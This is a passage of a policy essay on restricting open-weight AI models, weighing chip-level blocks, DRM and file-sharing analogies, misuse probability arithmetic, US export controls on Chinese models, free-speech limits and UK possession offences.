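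These shares show that China would struggle to replace American chips for training the biggest models or serving hundreds of millions of users, but they are less relevant to a block on published weights. The chips Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025 had the computing power of 132,000 H100s, or about 16,500 eight-GPU servers. If China didn't adopt the rule, people with access to even a few servers' worth of those chips could run the blocked models. Software is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since llama.cpp already supports GPUs from another Chinese maker, Moore Threads.

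### How long a large model stays off ordinary computers

Premise (5) is true in practice for models with up to about 40 billion weights. These models run at useful speeds on a gaming GPU, and some run well without one. A block on such a model would have to cover a large part of the world's personal computers.

Nearly everyone who wants to run an open model with a trillion weights or more at a useful speed needs a server, access to someone else's, or an unusually expensive desktop. A check on all of those machines would stop most people from running such models, but hundreds of thousands of suitable servers are already in use without one.

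This protection would last longer for the model than for its abilities. Kimi K2.6 will still need about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits in 2030, though more people may own a machine with that much memory by then. Models small enough for ordinary computers will probably match its abilities much sooner. Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The best models for a single gaming GPU trailed the closed ones by 6 to 12 months over roughly the same period. The difference suggests that an ability reached a gaming GPU about three to nine months after it first appeared in an open model.

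The figures for 2026 fit this range. The average lag for open models rose to four months, and the Qwen model was about 11 months behind, a difference of seven months. All these lags come from general benchmarks, and the gap could be longer for cyberattacks, where even the best open model is six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test Z.AI's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. If cyberattack skills spread as quickly as general ability, a model that fits on a gaming GPU could do the same sometime in 2027.

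Chips that enforce a block would not be widespread until 2031 at the earliest, on the schedule Ansari cites. By then, home computers will almost certainly be able to run models as capable as today's largest open ones, so the chips could do little to restrict those abilities. The chips could still delay the spread of abilities that are new to the largest open models at that time, probably by some months each.

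## What partial control is worth, and where the law can still apply it

Game publishers pay for protection they expect to fail, because a few weeks' delay is enough for them. The argument against DRM-style control, however, depends on the unstated assumption that control is worthless if somebody can evade it. Whether a delay, or a block that some people can evade, is also worth having against misuse depends on how the harm adds up and what people do with the extra time.

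### What twelve weeks are worth to a game publisher

Since 2014, publishers have added software called Denuvo to PC games to stop people from playing unauthorised copies. Once somebody cracks a game by removing or defeating this protection, anyone can download the cracked version for free. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used the timing of these cracks to estimate how much the protection is worth.

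heise's *Games*, an article from a German technology site, describes his sample as 86 Denuvo-protected games that came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would be misleading if crackers went for the best sellers first. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted how soon a game would fall. He found nothing, and neither price nor user ratings made a difference. This allowed him to treat the timing as close to random and use the games that were still protected to estimate what the cracked ones would have earned.

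Publishers rarely release sales figures, so as a proxy he combined the number of new user reviews on Steam with, for single-player games only, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He estimated that a crack cost a game about 19% of its revenue in each week the crack was available.

The total loss depended heavily on when the game was cracked, because games earn most of their money soon after release. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports that a crack in the release week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue. A crack after six weeks cost 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. These figures are consistent with a crack taking 19% of whatever a game would still have earned, if about a quarter of the revenue was yet to come at six weeks.

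Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since many players dislike it. His numbers are rough, because reviews and player counts may not follow sales exactly. Crackers may also have preferred some games for reasons he couldn't measure. But publishers' behaviour fits his conclusion. McNally (2026) explains in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that Denuvo charges by subscription, and publishers often remove it a couple of months after release.

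Even this short delay became harder to get in 2026. *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (Scullion, 2026) reports that a general bypass appeared at the end of 2025. It gave a hacker's software deep access to the player's computer, which put some people off. Then an anonymous cracker called voices38 began releasing ordinary cracks that removed the protection from one game after another. In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in California under section 1201, the US ban on circumvention.

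The cracking group DenuvOwO closed soon afterwards (Tagliaferri, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*), and the lawsuit may have frightened it off. But new cracks kept coming, and the lawsuit didn't stop voices38, the cracker it named. By late November, Denuvo's attempts to identify voices38 had failed (Sobiraj 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*).

Volckmann estimates, though, that even a crack on the first day costs a publisher only about a fifth of its revenue, because most buyers still pay when a free copy is available. Each pirate who would otherwise have bought the game costs the publisher one sale. A protection that turns half of those pirates into customers therefore recovers roughly half of the loss, largely regardless of which pirates it converts.

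### A thousand would-be misusers

Misuse can add up differently. Suppose that 1,000 people want to use a published model to cause serious harm, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each person's chance and n is the number of people. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 99.996%. Now suppose a rule stops 99% of them and leaves ten, still at 1% each. The chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A block that fails ten times has removed most of the danger.

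However, the ten who get through are unlikely to be typical, because getting past the block takes skill, money or patience, and so does a serious attack. If they are the most capable of the thousand and each has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The same block looks better when measured by the expected number of serious harms, which is the number of people multiplied by their average chance of causing one. If the thousand people have an average chance of 1%, the expected number is ten. The ten most capable people account for two of those, so a block that stops everyone else prevents eight.

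| Who can use the model | Chance of at least one serious harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, averaging 1% each | Nearly 100% | 10 |
| Ten typical people at 1% each | About 10% | 0.1 |
| The ten ablest at 20% each | About 89% | 2 |
| Ten typical people, plus 100 who copy their method | About 67% | 1.1 |

The last column is more useful for crimes such as extortion from companies. Each attack does its own damage, so preventing eight out of ten is a great success, as it would be for a publisher trying to prevent unauthorized copying. For harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic, one success is a catastrophe, so a block that leaves an 89% chance of it achieves little.

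The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one person's success or failure doesn't change anyone else's chance of success. Real attempts are often connected. Suppose all the attackers rely on the same software flaw, and there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists. Then they either all succeed or all fail. The chance of at least one harm is 1% whether ten people have the model or a thousand, and the block reduces only the number of victims.

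People who get through can also help others, so a rule that stops 99% of people on the first day may stop far fewer a month later. The last row of the table shows what happens if ten typical people publish an altered model or a way around the block and 100 others use it. This is the "break once, break everywhere" weakness that Biddle and colleagues found in most commercial DRM.

Nobody has measured how many would-be misusers a block would stop, so the 99% is only an assumption. Still, the example shows why it matters who would misuse a model. If a model is dangerous mainly because it lets unskilled people do things they could never do alone, a leaky block helps a great deal, since it stops those people. It helps much less if the model mainly lets experts work faster. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mostly from well-resourced groups, which would put those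 models nearer the 89% row.

### What defenders do with a delay

A game publisher benefits from a delay without doing anything further, because players buy the game in the meantime. Delaying misuse helps only if somebody uses the time to repair software, stock medicines or train staff, because a dangerous ability does not go away by itself.

Suppose open models gain a new ability to attack hospital networks. While the hospitals are unprepared, there is a 10% chance of a serious attack each month. Repairs take six months, after which the chance falls to 1% a month. If attackers and defenders both start today, the chance of at least one serious attack in the first year is about 50%. If a block delays the attackers by three months while the hospitals make repairs, the chance falls to 31%. A six-month delay reduces it to 6%.

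If the hospitals ignore the warning and start repairs only when the attackers arrive, a six-month delay leaves the year's risk at 47%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from preparing before they arrive. Future chips might provide a delay of some months, which could be quite valuable, but only for harms that defenders know how to prevent and can prevent in that time. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can update would gain little.

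The block could also slow defenders, some of whom use open models to look for flaws in their own systems. If it delays attackers by six months but lengthens repairs from six months to nine, the year's risk is about 29% instead of 6%. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an essay that opposes export controls on AI, makes the related argument that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and private models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The disagreement is partly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same public file, and the answer probably differs between fields such as computer security and biology.

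### Song servers and what replaced them

Methods that don't rely on a chip can also cause delay. Copyright owners slowed copying by targeting the places where people found the copies, and Biddle and colleagues describe how much this had achieved by 2002.

Until the mid-1990s, people copied cassettes and floppy disks for their friends. A copy could take weeks to arrive, and nobody could search for one. Around 1998, websites with large collections of songs appeared, many of them on machines at universities, companies and internet providers. Copyright owners sent the operators letters demanding that they stop and sued a few, and the sites soon disappeared from the mainstream.

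Napster, which started in 1999, tried to avoid this problem by leaving songs on its users' computers and keeping only a central index for searching them. But the index still made Napster a target, and a court ordered it first to block certain searches and then to police its whole network. As the index shrank, people left, which made the service less useful to everyone who remained.

Its successor Gnutella had no central index and no owner. But a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, while the rest downloaded without sharing anything. Those suppliers weren't anonymous, so lawyers could find them. Machines inside companies were especially easy to remove, because companies generally respect copyright, fear lawsuits and can order their staff to stop.

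Biddle and colleagues predicted that if legal action closed the global networks, people would go back to copying among friends, with much better equipment. Students in a dormitory would share with one another, and each would also belong to a family, a group of old school friends and perhaps a workplace. A few enthusiasts would carry popular files from one group to the next. Such networks are slower and harder to search than Napster was, but the law can hardly reach them as long as people don't share with strangers.

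### Model hosts, cloud providers and companies

Published models currently spread much as songs did in 1998, from a few large websites with known owners. A court or regulator could order Hugging Face to remove a model. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the United States could therefore ban a dangerous open model. He thinks anyone who wanted the model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law.

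That is too strong, because a person can get the file from a friend or a foreign website and run it on their own machine. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes for the opposing view, says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes" and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. His description fits small models better than large ones. At 100 megabits a second, the 4-gigabyte version of a small Llama model takes about five minutes to download, while the 1.4-terabyte Kimi K3 takes 31 hours.

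The size of a film had a similar effect in 2002. Biddle and colleagues thought that only someone very determined, or very short of money, would download one when a rental cost a few dollars. Removing the large models from fast, well-organised websites would likewise discourage casual users, but it would do less to stop a determined attacker, who can wait a day or borrow a portable drive.

An attacker also needs fewer files than a music fan did. People left Napster when its catalogue shrank because they wanted thousands of songs. Someone planning a cyberattack may need only one model, and only once, so a small group of friends sharing one good model can serve that person as well as Hugging Face can.

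Cloud providers could probably do more than websites, at least for models too big for home computers. A provider owns the machine, knows who pays for it and can check suspicious activity by hand. It could also run a lineage test on the weights a customer loads, and would have time to re-examine any match before acting on it. But confidential computing, which hides a developer's weights from its customers, can also hide a customer's weights from the provider. The provider would have to refuse to offer it or require some form of declaration.

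Businesses are the easiest group to influence. Biddle and colleagues thought piracy was less of a threat to sellers whose customers were corporations, since corporations mostly try to obey the law. If a government banned a model, banks and hospitals would soon stop using it, and their auditors would check that they had. MacCarthy counts this as a success, because ordinary companies would find a banned model as unattractive as anything else sold on the dark web.

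Whether a partly effective ban succeeds depends on its purpose. It would achieve most of what a government wanted if the aim was to stop its companies from depending on foreign software, but if the aim was to prevent cyberattacks, it would mainly take the model away from people who were not going to attack anyone. In the summer of 2026, American officials had both aims.

### American export rules and published weights

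US export rules restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners, but they have long exempted most software and technical information that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added a category for the weights of certain advanced models. As Gomes points out, the rule covered only closed models and excluded published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

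Gomes calls the exemption a paradox, because the government controlled models that companies already kept private and ignored those that anyone could download. But the exemption had a practical reason. A licence requirement makes an exporter wait for permission before handing something over, and a file on a public website has already been handed over. A government could instead require a licence before a developer first publishes its weights, but that would be a major change and would bind only developers within that government's reach.

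An order works differently on a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

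The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see this as a deliberate reply. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the damage to trust will last, because foreign customers learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

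The order took effect almost at once because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. An identical order to Z.AI a week after GLM-5.2's release could not have disabled any downloaded copies. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Controls on publishing open models would have drawbacks too. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the open access that makes these models valuable. It adds that such controls do little about misuse by people inside the country.

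### The summer dispute over Chinese models

Most of the argument in Washington concerned Chinese models, because so many people had started using them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures leave out people who run models on their own machines.

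A panel of several government agencies had already approved one possible measure, adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of banning Chinese AI models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that officials cited cybersecurity, and notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises Axios reporting on milder options, such as limits on government purchases and official security warnings. It adds that putting a company on the Entity List would effectively block American access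 to its technology without a licence. But the list formally restricts exports to the company, so it is poorly suited to stopping people from downloading a free file.

A White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

Nvidia and Anthropic both opposed a blanket ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Nvidia's position was predictable, because it sells chips to people who run open models. Anthropic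 competes with those models, so its opposition is more surprising, though the measures Amodei proposed would also hinder its Chinese rivals.

The government did not end up banning Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that by mid-October it had not put the Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, including bans on government procurement. Anthropic had meanwhile added technical defences against distillation, such as stopping users from editing conversation history.

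The administration has a voluntary safety review for powerful new models, which grew out of an executive order in June. MacCarthy writes that it apparently leaves out open models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. This is hard to confirm because, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes, the government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

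MacCarthy thinks a ban on open models as a class would be "a terrible idea". He wants every powerful model to go through the same review, with a ban on those that fail. A common objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, so the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. A better reply may be that the reviewers could strip out the safeguards themselves and judge what remains. The developer can safely publish the model if it is still harmless without them, and otherwise the reviewers will have found the danger before the weights are public.

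He also compares a ban on dangerous models with gun control and with laws against copyright infringement and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison is fair for harms that shrink as the number of offenders falls, but weaker for a harm that one person could cause on a huge scale.

The opponents' main worry is that American restrictions would help China. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to keep Chinese developers behind and pushed them to build cheaper models and give them away. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, also argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Uko mentions critics who expect a ban to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. These arguments are about competition, and someone could accept them all and still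 think a particular model was too dangerous to publish.

An American rule can't stop a Chinese company from uploading a file, which is a problem for both camps. MacCarthy would make safety review a condition of selling in the United States and use that requirement in talks with Beijing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also favour cooperation, and they point out that China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. That review evidently didn't stop companies from publishing capable models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so China would have to check for different dangers.

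### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing certain weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents concern computer programs. In the lawsuit over DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, the appeals court accepted that code can be speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It still upheld the ban on posting DeCSS, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code, but it later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

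Weights look less like speech than code does, because no person writes them and nobody can read an idea from a table of eight billion numbers. But developers make many choices in training a model, and researchers publish weights to share their results with colleagues. Even if courts treated weights as speech, a government could use the reasoning in the DeCSS case to argue that it was regulating what the model can do.

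The form of the law would also matter, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before anyone may publish. In 1965, when American states still licensed films, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. Vagle recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections whether or not courts require them. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the system years after developers had begun to rely on it.

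A rule about running a model, like the ones proposed for chips, raises less of a free-speech problem than a rule about publishing it. It would still need clear authority from Congress, which the broadcast flag rule lacked.

### Laws against having a particular model

A government can also make it a crime to possess something, however many copies exist. The United Kingdom has taken this approach with models that people build or alter to produce sexual images of children. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. In November 2025 ministers proposed an amendment to let approved testers check whether ordinary models can produce these images, because such testing would otherwise be legally risky.

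The offence covers anything "made or adapted" for the purpose, so renaming, quantizing or reordering the weights makes no difference, and it doesn't depend on a hash or a lineage test. A court can look at the training images, the owner's messages and what the model produces, and it has months to decide. A general image model that could be misused isn't covered unless somebody adapts it for that purpose.

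Police can enforce such a law only after they find the computer, so it punishes and deters people without physically stopping anyone. Deterrence is likely to work best on people with jobs and reputations to lose, and on websites that might otherwise host the files. The law also burdens few innocent people, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own a model adapted for this purpose.

Models that are good at cyberattacks are harder to outlaw in this way. A security team looking for flaws in its own network and a criminal looking for flaws in someone else's may have the same file. Britain's Computer Misuse Act deals with a similar problem for hacking tools by making it an offence to obtain a program or data intending to use it for a computer crime. The act could plausibly apply to weights, but the prosecutor would have to prove what the owner meant to do with the model.
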